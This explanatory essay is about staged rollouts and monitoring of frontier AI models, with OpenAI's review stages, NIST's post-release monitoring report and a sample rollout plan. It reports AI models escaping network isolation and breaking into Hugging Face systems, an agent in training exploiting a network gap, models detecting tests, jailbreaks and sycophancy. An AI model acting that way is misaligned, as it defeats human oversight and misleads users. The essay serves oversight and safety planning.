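A random 1% of ordinary users gives better evidence than partners or volunteers because, unlike them, it should include each language, age group and kind of request in roughly its usual proportion. The company can compare these users with others who still have the old model during the same week, so a news event that affects both groups won't look like an effect of the update.

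Even a random sample contains few attackers. If one in 100,000 of a company's 10 million users spends an hour a day attacking the system, there are 100 attackers. A 1% sample would contain one, who would spend seven hours a week on attacks, compared with 700 hours for all the attackers after full release. That attacker also has less to gain, because a trick that works on the new model works for only 1% of accounts. A clean week at 1% is therefore weak evidence about attacks, and the company has to rely on red teams instead. The sample also spreads users thinly, so few of them will work with others who have the new model, and problems that arise when many agents interact may not appear.

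General release is the first stage with the full mix of users and the full attention of attackers. Some failures will appear only then, so how quickly the developer can roll back the release matters as much as the evidence gathered beforehand.

If OpenAI had stopped the GPT-4o rollout at 1% of users, about 5 million people a week would have received the update instead of 500 million. Enough of them would still have complained that OpenAI might have recognised the problem almost as quickly. But it might also have dismissed the complaints, as it had discounted its testers' unease, because the ratings would still have looked good.

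### The dispute over restricted access

The main argument for starting with a few trusted users is that it limits the damage while people look for faults and repair them. If testers can still find universal jailbreaks shortly before a launch, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with GPT-5.6, a restricted stage gives the company time to fix some weaknesses before thousands of attackers start looking for them.

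How long a company can hold a model back depends partly on its rivals. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay reported that the Chinese models are rarely more than six to 12 months behind. A four-month delay may therefore use up most of the period in which nobody else has a similar model. That period still helps defenders who can repair their software before it ends, but one company's restrictions can't keep a capability out of circulation for long.

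A delay also needs a purpose. The pause on Anthropic's releases had one, since the company had found that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. If a company only waits, its safeguards won't improve, although defenders may repair more flaws in the meantime.

Critics of the June restrictions objected mainly to how officials chose the users. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without a law or a process. OpenAI hadn't named any of the approved customers. It went along with the arrangement but said it shouldn't become the long-term default.

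The critics also disputed whether the restrictions were justified. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action against Fable 5 had a factual basis. He has some stake in the matter as a senior executive at an AI security company. Still, the government's decision to restore the more powerful Mythos 5 first does look odd if raw capability was the concern. It makes more sense if officials cared mostly about who would use each model, since a small group of defenders can be vetted, while Fable 5 was meant for a wider public.

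Limiting access to a few companies has drawbacks even if the process is fair. Twenty companies with a better tool for finding flaws can protect themselves while a small hospital's software stays vulnerable. They may also gain a commercial advantage over competitors who weren't invited. Opening access to everyone at once would remove that advantage but would give attackers the tool on the same day as defenders.

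A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria for joining and let any organisation that meets them apply. OpenAI has two programmes for vetted users, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences, and Google runs one called Fairwind. Such programmes could admit a small hospital's security contractor as well as a large bank. Vetted users are still a poor sample of the public, so a company shouldn't go directly from them to everyone. It would learn much more about what general release will bring by first giving the model to a random share of ordinary users.

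### How OpenAI moves a model from one stage to the next

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides work on a frontier model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, 日本時事新聞 reports.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't consider alignment reliable enough yet to prevent harm on its own. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation. Internal deployment takes the model out of that isolation, so OpenAI first tests its alignment and how easily staff can monitor it, partly by replaying past coding work. It also adds the classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public product uses. Before external deployment, it runs more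 safety tests, asks outside groups to test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for misuse, including patterns that span several accounts.

OpenAI tightened these requirements after an incident in July 2026, when its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

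OpenAI now has a central control for research runs that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure doesn't apply to the public product, and it doesn't include the time people need to decide whether to give the order. In the September incident, a 35-second switch would have saved little time if staff had spent the two and a half hours working out what was happening.

Before OpenAI releases a model, its internal safety advisory group reviews two reports, one on what the model can do and one on how well its safeguards work. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A board committee can delay a release until it considers safety concerns resolved, as OpenAI (2025) stated in an update for the Paris AI summit.

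This separates the people who assess a release from those who approve it, though they all work for OpenAI. In November 2026 the company began admitting outside assessors, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture similar access. Outside assessors can discover that evidence is weak, but their access doesn't let them stop a release. Amodei has called for a law that would require matching improvements in safety before a model that reaches certain levels of capability could be trained or used.

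### Monitoring duties after release

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is document AI 800-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It concludes that pre-release tests are valuable but limited, because developers mostly run them in controlled conditions, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

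Under one definition, a system is deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". By that standard, monitoring should start with the first 20 customers or the first staff users. A company that waits for general release will have no earlier figures to compare with.

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six areas. Applied to the invented chatbot, they might look like this:

| Area | What the company could watch |
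|---|---|
| Functionality | The filter's sensitivity in each user group |
| Operations | How long flagged conversations wait |
| Human factors | Whether users come to rely on flattering answers |
| Security | New jailbreaks and stolen accounts |
| Compliance | Whether staff report incidents on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether heavy users end up better or worse off |

A company will find the first two areas easiest, because its own systems already hold much of the data. The GPT-4o problem fell mostly in the third area and the last. Rao and colleagues found few agreed methods for any of this, and they list how often to monitor and how much to automate among the open questions. The experts they consulted also said it was difficult to share information about incidents, expand monitoring quickly and hire qualified people. The document records gaps that others still have to fill, but it imposes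 no duties. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply, including by monitoring a model after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to match the code, provides for risk assessments after deployment, with monitoring as one source of information. Under the code, developers should also update the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

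Six months is a sensible interval for checking whether a model's risks have changed as people build new tools around it, but it is much too long for deciding whether to continue a rollout. The whole GPT-4o episode lasted less than a week, so a company that meets the formal duty still needs its own daily figures.

The rules also focus on single incidents that cause very large harm. OpenAI's framework defines a systemic risk as one where a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. A chatbot that gives slightly harmful advice to 500 million people might do more total damage without causing any incident that large. The sycophantic update would probably have fallen outside the definition, although OpenAI considered it serious enough to withdraw.

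### What to settle before each stage

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company safety policies commonly specify when developers should test a model and what would make them halt its development. The company should write down similar conditions before each stage of a rollout, while nobody yet has a launch date to defend. The invented chatbot's makers could start with the following plan for a new model. Its limits are judgements and should be stricter for a model that can do more harm.

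| Widen to | Evidence needed first | Signals that halt the stage | Who decides to widen | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Replayed tasks show no rise in serious misbehaviour; monitors catch planted cases | The model evades a restriction | Head of safety | Minutes |
| Vetted partners | Outside testers need longer than an agreed time to break the safeguards | A universal jailbreak, or access for someone the company hasn't vetted | Leadership, on a safety group's advice | Minutes |
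| A random 1% of users | The safety group has answered every tester's objection in writing; tests cover sycophancy and other faults that users may like | One severe failure, or more minor ones than forecast | Leadership, with a board committee able to delay | Hours |
| Twice as many users, repeatedly | The last stage stayed within its limits for as long as harm takes to surface; reviewers pass a test with planted cases | Sensitivity falls in any user group, or flags wait too long | The same | About a day at full size |
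| Anyone, as a download | The harm would be tolerable with every safeguard removed | None that would help | The board | Never |

The reversal times are targets, except for the day OpenAI took to roll back GPT-4o. A company can test its targets by switching a few users back to the old model before it has to switch everyone. To do this, it needs to keep the old model running, with enough computers to serve all users, for as long as it might need to roll back. Rolling back agents is harder, because stopping one mid-task could leave files half changed, and another agent restarting the task could repeat a payment.

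The people named in the table should have to approve any widening, but any senior staff member on duty should be able to halt a stage without asking them. A mistaken halt loses the company a day or so of growth. If the person on duty has to reach an executive on a Saturday first, a harmful model stays in use until the executive responds.

Restoring the old model stops new failures but doesn't undo earlier ones. An attacker still has any instructions they copied, and a user who quit a job on the chatbot's advice is still out of work. After a halt, the company therefore has to search the affected conversations for people it can still help. If 1% of users had the new model, staff might be able to contact everyone at serious risk. If everyone had it, staff would have a hundred times as many conversations to search, and the reviewers may already be busy.
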